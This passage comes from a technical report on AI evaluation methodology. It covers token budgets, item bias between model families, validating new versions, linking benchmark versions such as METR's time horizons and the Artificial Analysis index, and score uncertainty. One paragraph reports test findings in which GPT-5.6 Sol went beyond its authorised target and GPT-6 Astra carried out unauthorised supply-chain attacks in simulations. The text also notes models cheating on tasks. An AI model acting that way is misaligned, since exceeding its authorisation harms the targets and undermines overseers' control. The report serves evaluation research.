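| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

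The large gains are less certain than they look. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they were not, so some of it came from extra guesses. Unlimited guesses are realistic for an attacker, who can see whether an attack worked, but not for a patient who needs one reliable answer.

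The budget affected model generations differently, which matters most for validation. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. A test with a small budget can therefore understate how much better a new model is. However, splitting the same total budget into ten separate attempts helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. Whether a larger budget favours the newer model thus depends on how the evaluator uses it.

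On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Some of the cyber data come from UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which also concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at the same budgets, across a wide range, and publishing the whole curve of score against budget. An index could at least report one score for a small budget and another for a large one.

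### Items that favour one family

A test can still favour one family when every model runs with the same settings. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item is easier for one group of models than for another group of equal overall ability. In the one-parameter IRT model, it appears as an extra term:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j + \gamma_{jg}$$

Here $\theta_i$ and $b_j$ are ability and difficulty, as before, and $\gamma_{jg}$ is the additional advantage that family *g* has on item *j*. Measurement invariance holds if $\gamma_{jg}$ is zero for every item and family. Equally able models then have the same chance of success on an item, whichever family they belong to.

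Suppose families A and B have equal overall ability, but A's models solve a certain item 80% of the time and B's solve it 50% of the time. The gap in log-odds is:

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

This is a big gap, equivalent to one model leading another by about 250 points on CAISI's scale. The next table shows what happens when a benchmark contains many such items and both families solve 65% of the rest.

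| Share of items favouring A | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 0 |
| 10% | 66.5% | 63.5% | 3 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 57.5% | 15 |
| 100% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 30 |

One such item in thirty is enough to give A a one-point lead. The benchmark can also rank the weaker model first. Suppose a slightly better model from family B solves 67% of the neutral items and 52% of those that favour A. If a tenth of the items favour A, this model scores 65.5%, below A's 66.5%. Real benchmarks also contain items that favour B, which cancel some of the effect.

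The bias is hardest to detect in the last row, where it is largest. If every item favours A by the same amount, IRT will estimate A's ability as 1.39 higher, and no item will look unusual. Evaluators can recognise DIF only by comparing items with anchors, which are items they trust to be neutral.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used this approach to compare translations of the same questions. They chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They used these to align each language's difficulty scale with the English one, then tested whether any other item had become easier or harder in translation. They traced the differences to particular items rather than whole languages. An evaluator could compare model families in the same way, but would miss any bias that all the anchors share.

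*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) lists the degrees of invariance in factor analysis. Groups may have equal loadings, then also equal intercepts, and then also equal residual variances. An intercept is the benchmark result at the zero point of the ability scale. To compare the average abilities of two families, an evaluator needs equal loadings and equal intercepts. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that research on language models has largely ignored the assumption of equal loadings. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), where language models imitated human respondents, 15 to 22 of the 44 items in a personality questionnaire had different loadings for different models. Loadings may differ less on capability tests, but evaluators need to check whether they do.

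### How much near-tied rankings depend on the items

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether DIF affects real rankings. They used answers to individual items from models in five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. For each of five benchmarks, they proceeded as follows:

1. Divide the models into two halves, keeping all models from the same owner together.
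2. In one half, estimate which items favour particular families after adjusting for the models' abilities.
3. Within each subject and difficulty level, keep the half of the items with the least DIF.
4. Rank the models in the other half on the full benchmark and on the low-DIF items, then swap the halves and repeat.

Any shorter test will change some rankings, so they also drew 1,000 random subsets with the same length and mix of subjects and difficulty. The rankings covered 204 to 673 models per benchmark.

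Overall, only 2.5–4.2% of model pairs from different families switched order. The table shows how often pairs within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark switched order.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Switched on low-DIF items | Switched on random subsets (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
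| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

When two models' MMLU-Pro scores differed by less than a point, the higher-scoring model also led on the low-DIF items only slightly more than half the time. On WinoGrande, scoring models on only the low-DIF items changed their order no more often than scoring them on random items did.

Family differences explain only part of this. In the four benchmarks with an effect, near-tied models from the same family also switched about 10 percentage points more often than on random subsets. For models from different families, the excess was 7 to 18 points larger. It totaled 16.9 to 28.6 points in the main analysis and 7.5 to 23.1 points when Zheng and Yang adjusted for ability with a different statistical method. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

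The model families and benchmarks in the study are not those at the frontier today, so the percentages may not apply to the latest models. Zheng and Yang's advice probably still applies. They recommend that anyone who reports a lead of less than one point also show that the lead holds when the mix of items changes.

### Bias or a real difference in skill?

The low-DIF items don't necessarily make a better test. Suppose the item with success rates of 80% and 50% requires a short program, and family A's developer trained its models heavily on code. A's advantage is legitimate if the score is supposed to cover programming, but it is bias if the score is supposed to measure knowledge of chemistry and the program is incidental. The results are the same in both cases, so a statistical test can't distinguish them without a definition of what the score should measure.

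The amount of DIF also depends on how many abilities the statistical model includes. With a single general ability, A's strength in programming appears as DIF on every programming item. If the evaluator adds a separate programming ability, that DIF disappears. Zheng and Yang's procedure selected 8 to 128 abilities, depending on the benchmark. They acknowledge that their DIF estimates may still include some real differences in capability.

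They also checked whether the content of the items could explain the high DIF. Two language models labelled the content of 250 pairs of similar items. Only one item in each pair had high DIF, and the models were not shown which. None of the ten main features they labelled reliably distinguished the high-DIF items from the others. The cause may be a finer difference in content, or some developers may have trained on particular items.

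An evaluator can check by writing new items that require the same skill but use different wording and formats. If A keeps its advantage, A's models are probably better at the skill. If the advantage disappears, they had probably benefited from the original format or seen similar questions.

Deleting high-DIF items without this check would be particularly dangerous for a risk score. If one model family is unusually good at a certain kind of cyberattack, its successes on those items will look like DIF, and deleting them will hide that ability from the score.

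### When a validation carries over to a new version

A new version will usually get a different score, but the validation carries over if the score still predicts the same things as before. The evidence on harnesses, budgets and DIF suggests the following checks, though they are not an established standard.

| Change | What may be different | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New host, compressed weights or an update to a served model | The score | A fixed set of items |
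| Longer reasoning or a larger token budget | The score and the lead over other models | The benchmarks at several budgets |
| New tools or a new scaffold | Which tasks are hard | All the benchmarks, and predictions for held-back ones |
| New training method | How benchmarks relate to each other and to real work | Predictions for held-back benchmarks, agreement with the criterion, and DIF between the old and new versions |
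| New base model or developer | Any of these | A full validation that holds out the new family |

Before testing a new version on the held-back benchmarks, the evaluator can use the old equation to predict its results. If the prediction errors are about as large as they were for earlier models, the evaluator has some reason to keep using the score. Small errors on one new model are only weak evidence that the score still works, but a single very large error is a good reason to stop relying on it for that version.

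Developers also have to decide which new abilities need a separate assessment. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the AI developers' industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that extended reasoning or computer use may need one even if the model scores lower on traditional benchmarks, while basic computer use or a longer context may not need one if it doesn't help an attacker do more than existing methods allow. This principle is sensible but hard to apply without testing. Few people would have guessed that changing how a model stores its notes and reasoning could raise a score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

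A validation can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because users find better prompts and build better tools. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may set a date for reassessment. It also describes attempts to test a snapshot of a model during training, then use automated measurements to check that later training has not changed the model too much. It warns that these techniques are not yet reliable.

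### Detecting changes in a served model

A customer can detect an unannounced change by running the same items at regular intervals with the same prompt, settings and grader. Suppose the purchasing agency does this with 500 private items, and the model gets 400 right in March and 385 in April. Some answers will change by chance, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the agency should compare the results item by item.

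If 20 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the model has probably got worse. Chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided about 0.4% of the time. If 40 answers went from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right, the total falls by the same 15, but chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided about 8% of the time.

A model can also change without changing its total score. To detect this, the agency can compare individual answers between runs, using two runs on the same day to see how many answers normally differ. If 30 answers normally differ but 90 differ in April, the developer has probably changed something, even if the number of correct answers is still 400.

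Running an open-weight model with fixed weights each time would also help. If its results change too, the cause is more likely to be the grader or the test software. The agency should be particularly cautious about a rise in the served model's score, because that model's developer has received the questions many times. It should keep some questions in reserve and use them when the score rises unexpectedly.

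### Comparing a new model with one already judged safe

Full safety studies are expensive, so developers often compare a new model with an earlier one. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment and describes two arguments for accepting a new model. The model may be acceptable because it is less capable than one that was safe without safeguards. It may also be acceptable because it is about as capable as a model that was safe with safeguards, and will have similar ones. The tests are mostly automated benchmarks and take a few days.

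This works well for a model that is clearly weaker in every relevant area. It is less reliable for a model near a dangerous level of capability. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a small gain on a benchmark could then reflect meaningful progress towards that level.

Comparing scores between models can mislead for reasons already discussed. A new model may match the old one overall but be stronger in one dangerous area, as GLM-5.2 was in cyber capability relative to its general score. It may also match the old model at a small token budget but overtake it at a large one. Two models will also look similar on any benchmark that is saturated or too small to separate them.

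Small differences can also add up. Suppose a developer releases five versions, each 50 points above the last on CAISI's scale, and judges each one safe because it is close to its predecessor. The fifth is 250 points above the original model, so its odds of success on any task are about four times as high. Developers should therefore compare each version with the last model that had a full assessment. Many of them set a performance increase or a time period that triggers a fuller assessment, but this prevents the problem only if they measure both from the last fully assessed model.

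Capability benchmarks also reveal little about how a model will behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a test using difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But UK AISI found that in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

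Both results may be correct, since the tests present different situations. OpenAI designed its test in response to a known incident, and if it also trained Astra to avoid that kind of failure, the test would make Astra look safer than it is in general. A developer would have judged Astra safer than its predecessor using OpenAI's test alone, but more dangerous using only UK AISI's.

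## How can scores stay comparable when the benchmarks change?

Evaluators revise their tests almost as often as developers revise their models. Artificial Analysis launched version 4 of its Intelligence Index in January 2026 and had reached version 5.0.1 by November, with at least five other versions in between. A score of 50 in January and a score of 50 in November therefore come from different tests. To compare them, evaluators need linking, which uses items or models shared by both versions to put the scores on a common scale.

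### Why evaluators change their tests

The most common reason is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is across 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error they would expect from a test of that size:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

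A value of *S* near 1 means chance could easily explain the gap. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (*S* of 0.7 or more).

That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 91% on a test of 400 questions. With the usual standard error, *S* is 0.007, which falls in the lowest of their five categories. With theirs, which treats the test as if it had 20 questions, *S* is 0.78, and the benchmark counts as highly saturated. When they used the usual formula on the real data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence about which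 benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are saturated.

The formula also ignores whether the scores are high. Five models scoring 10% would get the same label as five models scoring 98%. Akhtar and colleagues call the first case stagnation and point out that such a benchmark may become useful again when better models arrive.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own: 54.5% of those over five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error, which the formula turns into a lower *S* for the same gap.

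Evaluators also have to repair faulty items. Some coding tasks, for example, have tests that reject working programs. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had this flaw. Scores on a benchmark with faulty items can level off well below 100% even if the models keep improving.

IRT can help find these items. If strong models fail a question more often than weak models, the answer key may be wrong. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Land and Bikel that uses IRT to flag likely labelling errors and ambiguous questions. Someone still has to read the flagged questions, because strong models can also fail a fair question that contains a trap.

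Correcting faulty items raises some scores more than others. Suppose 10 of 100 questions have wrong answers in the key. A model that solves every question scores 90%, and a model that solves 40% of both the correctly and the incorrectly keyed questions scores 36%. After the correction they score 100% and 40%, so the stronger model gains 10 points and the weaker one gains 4. An evaluator who has kept the models' answers can mark them again with the corrected key, which gives exact new scores without linking or new runs. This does not work if the wording of the questions has changed.

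Benchmarks are also revised because test questions leak. Artificial Analysis has therefore given more weight to private tests, from 20% of its index in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they warn against relying on secrecy to keep a benchmark useful. However, only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so they could have missed a large difference. The purpose of secrecy is also to stop developers from training on the questions, and a private test will still saturate once models become good enough at what it covers.

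Finally, evaluators add tasks to measure something new, such as longer projects or work in business software. Scores are hardest to link across these changes, because a model's old score may be a poor predictor of how well it does the new kind of work.

### Linking an old test to a new one

Two versions of a test can be linked only if they share anchors, which are either items that appear in both versions or models that take both. Educational testers often use anchor items, as *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* describes, because students learn between exams. AI evaluators can also use anchor models, because a model with fixed weights does not learn from taking a test.

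The tutorial *IRT Equating using mirt* sets out three ways to use anchor items:

- Fit each version separately, then compare the two sets of estimates for the shared items to work out how one scale converts into the other.
- Fit the old version, then hold the shared items at their old values while fitting the new version.
- Fit both versions together, as one large table with gaps.

With anchor models, the evaluator can compare scores directly. Costa uses a linear link:

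$$g(Y_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\, g(Y_{\text{old}}) + \varepsilon$$

Here *g* is a transformation of the scores, such as the log-odds. If β is 1, the new test shifts every score by the same amount, α. If β is greater than 1, the new test also stretches the scale, so the same two models end up further apart.

Suppose models A, B and C take both versions of a test, while model D takes only the old one. The table shows results for two possible new tests, with D's scores on them predicted from the link.

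| Model | Old test | New test: shift | New test: stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| B | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 75% | 84% |
| D | 96% | 90% | 96% |

On the old test, the odds of success are 1 for A, 3 for B, 9 for C and 27 for D. The shift divides all of these by three, which gives α = −1.10 and β = 1. The stretch gives α = −1.65 and β = 1.5. The evaluator can find the slope, β, from A and C. Their log-odds differ by 2.20 both on the old test and after the shift, so the slope is 1. After the stretch they differ by 3.30, so the slope is 3.30 divided by 2.20, or 1.5.

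An evaluator who used only B as an anchor could not tell these two new tests apart, because B scores 50% on both. With two anchors, they could calculate a slope but not check whether a straight line is the right link. The anchors should also be far apart, because the same error in a score changes the slope much more when the anchors are close together.

The difference between a shift and a stretch matters most for trends. If developers released A, B, C and D at six-month intervals, the odds triple every six months on the old test and still do after a shift. After the stretch, they grow by a factor of 5.2 every six months, so progress appears to have sped up by half even though the models are the same.

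Whether a change looks like a shift or a stretch also depends on the transformation. In the shift column, the slope for A, B and C is 1 in log-odds, but about 1.22 in percentages and 1.84 in logarithms of percentages. The slopes differ because strong models' scores bunch together near 100% on the old test, and only log-odds correct for this.

Costa found the same pattern in real data for six models that took both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds (95% interval 0.79 to 1.16), 1.04 with the similar probit transformation, 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 in logarithms. An evaluator could report either a shift or a large stretch from the same data, so they should choose the transformation before seeing the results. Costa presents this as a stress test of linking rather than a conversion to use in practice, because MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and requires more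 reasoning.

IRT still needs good anchors. Suppose an evaluator links two versions of a benchmark through ten old items, four of which have leaked since the first version. If the leak has raised new models' log-odds of solving those four by 2, the new models will appear stronger by roughly 0.8 on average, or about 145 points on CAISI's scale. The new items will also look harder than they are, so the error will affect later models that never saw the leaked items. A few leaked anchors will show up as DIF between old and new models, but if most anchors have leaked, the sound ones will look like the exceptions.

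### Adding benchmarks to a frozen scale

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, tested the method that holds old items at their old values. Psychometricians call it fixed parameter calibration, although it has nothing to do with calibration in the sense of accurate probabilities. It works like this:

1. Fit an IRT model with several abilities to the first benchmark, using a group of reference models.
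2. Sort the items into clusters with similar properties and keep the most typical item from each cluster as an anchor.
3. When a new benchmark arrives, fit its items while holding all earlier anchors fixed, then choose anchors from the new benchmark too.
4. Give each new model only the anchors, estimate its abilities, and predict its score on the full set of benchmarks.

The researchers tested this on six benchmarks with 395 models, and on the 57 subjects of MMLU with 428 models. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The errors did not grow as more benchmarks were added, and were about as small as when the researchers refitted everything jointly at each step. Joint refitting took more work with each added benchmark, while adding a benchmark to the frozen scale always took the same amount.

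These results should help evaluators save money, but they provide less evidence about whether scores stay comparable over time. Each model had already answered 100 questions from the new benchmark before the researchers predicted its score, so the prediction was closer to a test on held-back questions than to a test on a held-back benchmark. A simple average over 100 random questions would typically be off by only 3 or 4 points. On the MMLU subjects, using random questions worked about as well for ranking models as the frozen IRT scale. With 50 questions per subject, the rank correlation with the full results was 0.91 for random questions and 0.90 for the IRT scale.

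The researchers also simulated the passage of time by adding existing benchmarks in random order. In reality, later benchmarks are usually harder, later models are stronger, and some anchors leak. A fairer test would add benchmarks in order of release and use only models available at each date.

Frontier evaluators may not have enough models to use this method. On the six benchmarks, the results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable with about 100, although 25 were enough for MMLU. CAISI had 35 models for its whole scale.

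Extending a frozen scale upward is also difficult. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes a bank of anchor items that grows only when a model falls outside the bank's range. An automated search then generates items that the model passes about half the time, and a panel of reference models takes these items to place them on the old scale. But if every model on the panel fails the new items, the evaluator learns only that they are too hard for the panel. The panel therefore needs some models nearly as strong as the one under test, and these may not exist when a new model is far ahead.

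### METR's change from version 1.0 to 1.1

In January 2026, METR revised its time horizons and expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, models could cheat, or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which UK AISI developed.

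METR published old and new horizons for seven models:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

METR notes that the new values generally fall within the old confidence intervals. The only exception is the November GPT-4. This is only mildly reassuring, because the intervals are wide and allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas most of the tasks in version 1.1 were already in version 1.0. The changes also follow a pattern, with values falling for the weakest models and rising for the others.

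Costa fitted a line relating seven models' horizons on the old version to their horizons on the new one, using a logarithmic scale, and found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 10 on the old version would differ by a factor of about 16 on the new one. The seven pairs in the table give a slope of 1.26. Costa used data from August, and the difference may be due to a modelling correction that METR (2026) mentions in a progress report.

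A stretched scale makes progress look faster, and METR's estimate of the pace of progress did rise. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but 20% is roughly the fall in the doubling time. The growth rate rose by 26%, which matches the slope of 1.26 almost exactly, although the two trends do not cover quite the same models. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new version measures a slightly different quantity.

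However, the evidence for a stretch comes almost entirely from the two versions of GPT-4. Without them, the other five models in the table give a slope of 1.03, which looks like a shift, though five models so close together can't show which it is. Costa left out one model at a time and got slopes from 1.13 to 1.28, but this check could not reveal the problem because at least one version of GPT-4 always remained. Tests of a link should leave out models from the same family together, as tests of a score should.

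The new software may explain part of the fall. When METR ran GPT-4o on the old tasks, its horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software, Vivaria, and 6.0 minutes with the new software, Inspect. METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, found very small differences, and concluded that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. It tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, so the software can't explain that model's fall.

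METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 barely changed, at 196 days. But METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so this trend combines old horizons for those models with new ones for later models. If the new version does stretch the scale, the early models would probably have shorter horizons on it, and the long-run trend would be steeper. The similar long-run figures are therefore weak evidence that the revision left the trend unchanged.

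### How many shared models does a link need?

Seven models are too few for a precise link. Costa calculated that the METR and MMLU comparisons each had an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if it was about 25% or more. To detect a 10% stretch, an evaluator would need about 31 shared models for METR's horizons and 23 for MMLU. A 10% stretch matters because it would shorten a doubling time of 131 days to 119.

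These numbers hold if the additional models are as noisy and as spread out as the existing ones. An evaluator can use fewer models by choosing anchors from across the old range of scores. The anchors should also come from different model families, since several versions of GPT-4 may respond the same way to a change in the benchmark.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and its regression treats the old scores as exact, even though METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on version 1.0 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Random errors in the old scores tend to make a slope look shallower than it is, so the true stretch could be larger. But the two versions share many tasks, which makes their errors similar and can make the slope look too steep. Costa acknowledges that a method allowing for errors in both versions would be better.

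A link based on more models should also be possible. Costa used seven of the 14 models that METR re-estimated with version 1.1, and METR's data are public. An analyst could add the other seven and compare results on only the tasks that METR left unchanged. If the slope on those tasks were close to 1, the stretch would probably come from the new and revised tasks.

### Restart, re-estimate or freeze

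An evaluator who changes a benchmark suite can restart the index, re-estimate all past scores, or keep the old scale fixed and link new tests to it.

| Policy | Trends | Thresholds | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | break at each new version | need to be set again | refer to a scale no longer in use |
| Re-estimate | are continuous, but past values can change | can be crossed by a model that has not changed | may look wrong later |
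| Freeze and link | are continuous if the links are sound | keep their meaning if the anchors are sound | stay comparable, including any old errors |

Artificial Analysis restarts its index, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 in August 2026 with a score of 63, and scored 51 on version 4.3 a month later. According to VentureBeat, the best models had scored 50 or below when version 4.0 appeared in January. A plot of the published top scores would show a rise to 63 by August and then a fall to 53, although no model had become worse. Artificial Analysis updates the scores on its site, so readers can compare models within one version, but they may be misled if they compare a current score with one in an old article or contract.

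A restart can also change the gap between two models. Artificial Analysis first said that GPT-6 Astra "sits beside GPT-5.6 Sol", in a statement Willison quotes. Astra led Sol by 4 points on version 4.2, published on 4 September, and by 6 points on version 4.3, where it tied for first place. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis was reporting that tie as its main result. About 2 of the 6 points come from Astra's 19-point lead over Sol on the new Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a 10% weight.

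Each change had good reasons. GPQA Diamond had saturated, and the new versions gave more weight to private tests. Artificial Analysis had been planning a larger revision for months and says it held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. But it made these changes within days of a launch, when it already knew how the new model had scored. Outsiders can't tell whether those results influenced the choice of tests. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers set rules for revision and retirement when they design a benchmark. Such rules would largely remove this doubt.

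Even small revisions need checking. Version 4.1.1 mainly replaced the AI models that grade answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

The ECI takes the second approach. Epoch AI fits all its benchmarks together, so a new benchmark can change the estimates for every model, including old models. This uses all the available evidence and lets Epoch AI correct past mistakes. But Ho and colleagues found that the fit is sensitive to which benchmarks it includes.

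Epoch AI's index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but other models' scores can still change when benchmarks are added. Suppose new benchmarks show that the capability gap between these two models is 10% smaller than Epoch AI thought, and nothing else changes. A model that scored 170 would rise to 172.2, because the index measures its lead over GPT-5 in units of that gap. Researchers studying trends can download the latest scores and repeat their analysis. But if a legal duty depends on the score, a regulator would find it hard to justify applying that duty to a model because a new mathematics benchmark raised its score.

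Freezing the scale suits thresholds better, because a model's score changes only if someone retests it. However, every new link adds error. If each link has an independent error of 5% in its slope, four links will have a combined error of about 10%. A frozen scale also keeps the faults of the original suite, and its anchors become less useful as they leak or become too easy.

An evaluator who moves to a new scale has to convert the thresholds as well as the scores. Suppose a regulator has attached duties to every model above 1000 on CAISI's scale, and a revised suite leaves a score of 800 unchanged but stretches distances from it by a factor of 1.2. A model that scored 980 now scores 1016 without having become more capable, so the threshold should move to 1040. But if that factor is as uncertain as Costa's estimate for METR, the right threshold could be anywhere from 1004 to 1078. The regulator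 would need to test a model that scored 1050 on the new scale more thoroughly, because it could be on either side of the old threshold.

An evaluator can combine these policies by using a frozen scale for decisions and a re-estimated one for research. METR already shows its version 1.0 and version 1.1 horizons side by side. Whatever the policy, anyone who bases a decision on a score should record the version and keep a dated copy of the data. If a re-estimate later moves a model across a threshold, they can check whether the model's own results changed or only the scale did.

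### Why retired models should stay available

Each of these policies works better if evaluators can still run old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had version 1.0 horizons. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some were too far behind the frontier when they came out to affect the trend. The last group could still have served as anchors. Two models have results on the new tasks only because METR ran them before their developer withdrew them.

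Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) reports that Google's Android team moved its coding benchmark to a new testing framework on 8 July 2026 and archived six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT OSS 120B. Unless the team had already run those models on the new framework, it gave up a chance to use them as anchors to measure how the move affected scores.

Open-weight models are the easiest to keep, and Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of them repeatedly. But none of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample had a METR time horizon, so METR would first have to test some. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, so they can't anchor the top of the scale. For that, developers would have to keep retired closed models available to evaluators with the exact weights and settings unchanged, since an updated model under the same name is not a reliable anchor.

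Evaluators who can't count on keeping access to current models should run them on drafts of the next test while they still can. METR may need to do this soon, since its progress report describes the expanded suite as already nearly saturated.

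## How uncertain is a score?

A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly might have answered 65 or 75 of another 100 questions of the same kind. The standard error measures this variation. If the questions are independent of one another, it is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

If a model answers 70 of 100 independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 61% to 79%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. This calculation usually overstates the score's precision, because test questions are rarely independent and it leaves out sources of error other than the choice of questions.

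### Questions that come in groups

Suppose the 100 questions cover 20 documents, with five questions on each. A model that misreads a document will probably get several of its questions wrong. If the results within a document have a correlation of 0.5, the squared standard error grows by a factor of:

$$1 + (5 - 1) \times 0.5 = 3$$

The standard error rises from 4.6 to 7.9 points, the same as for 33 independent questions. *Enough is enough*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar point about a zoology test, where a thousand questions would each contribute their full share of information only if each were independent of all the others.

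Even a weak correlation between questions in the same group can make a score much less certain when the groups are large. MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. If the questions were independent, a score of 70% would have a standard error of 0.4 points. With a correlation of 0.05 within subjects of equal size, the standard error would be 1.4 points, the same as for about 1,060 independent questions. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, put the effective number of questions closer to 57 than to 14,042, because questions on the same subject share topics, sources and formats.

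Resampling by subject changed their own results. They examined how nine features of a question's wording relate to its difficulty, and whether these relationships differ between science and technology subjects and the rest. Five of the nine relationships differed significantly when they treated the questions as independent, but only one did when they resampled by subject.

### Two models on the same questions

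An evaluator can often compare two models more precisely than either model's standard error suggests, because both models face the same easy and hard questions. Suppose model A solves 70 of 100 questions and model B solves 60:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 56 | 14 |
| A wrong | 4 | 26 |

If the models had taken separate tests, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 6.7 points and a 95% interval from −3 to 23, so B might well be the better model. But they gave the same result on 82 questions, and only the other 18 help to separate them. The standard error for a paired comparison is:

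$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_{A} + n_{B} - \frac{(n_{A} - n_{B})^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{14 + 4 - 1}}{100} \approx 0.041$$

Here $n_A$ is the number of questions that only A solved, and $n_B$ the number that only B solved. The interval now runs from 2 to 18 points, so A is probably better at questions of this kind. Readers can't calculate this interval from two published totals, which is another reason to release item-level results. If the questions come in groups, the evaluator should compare the models group by group.

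### These questions or questions like them

The standard error of 4.6 points applies to a claim about similar questions in general. For a claim about these particular 100 questions, the choice of questions adds no error, and only the model's inconsistency from run to run matters. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also known as NIST AI 800-3, call performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The squared standard errors are:

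$$\text{fixed set: } \frac{W}{nr} \qquad\qquad \text{population: } \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nr}$$

There are *n* questions and *r* runs of each. *B* is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same question. The table gives standard errors for two imaginary models that both average 70% on 100 questions.

| Model | Fixed set, 1 run | Fixed set, 10 runs | Population, 1 run | Population, 10 runs |
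|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 70 questions | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Has a 70% chance on every question | 4.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Repeating the test adds no information about the first model, because its results never change. The evaluator needs more questions to learn how that model would do on similar ones. For the second model, running each question ten times is as informative as using ten times as many questions.

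Real models fall between these extremes. NIST's *New Report* summarises results for a group of models that averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Penguins in a Table and Formal Fallacies. On Penguins, the models answered the same question more consistently than on Formal Fallacies, but their performance varied more between questions. Extra questions would therefore reduce the uncertainty more on Penguins, and extra runs would reduce it more on Formal Fallacies.

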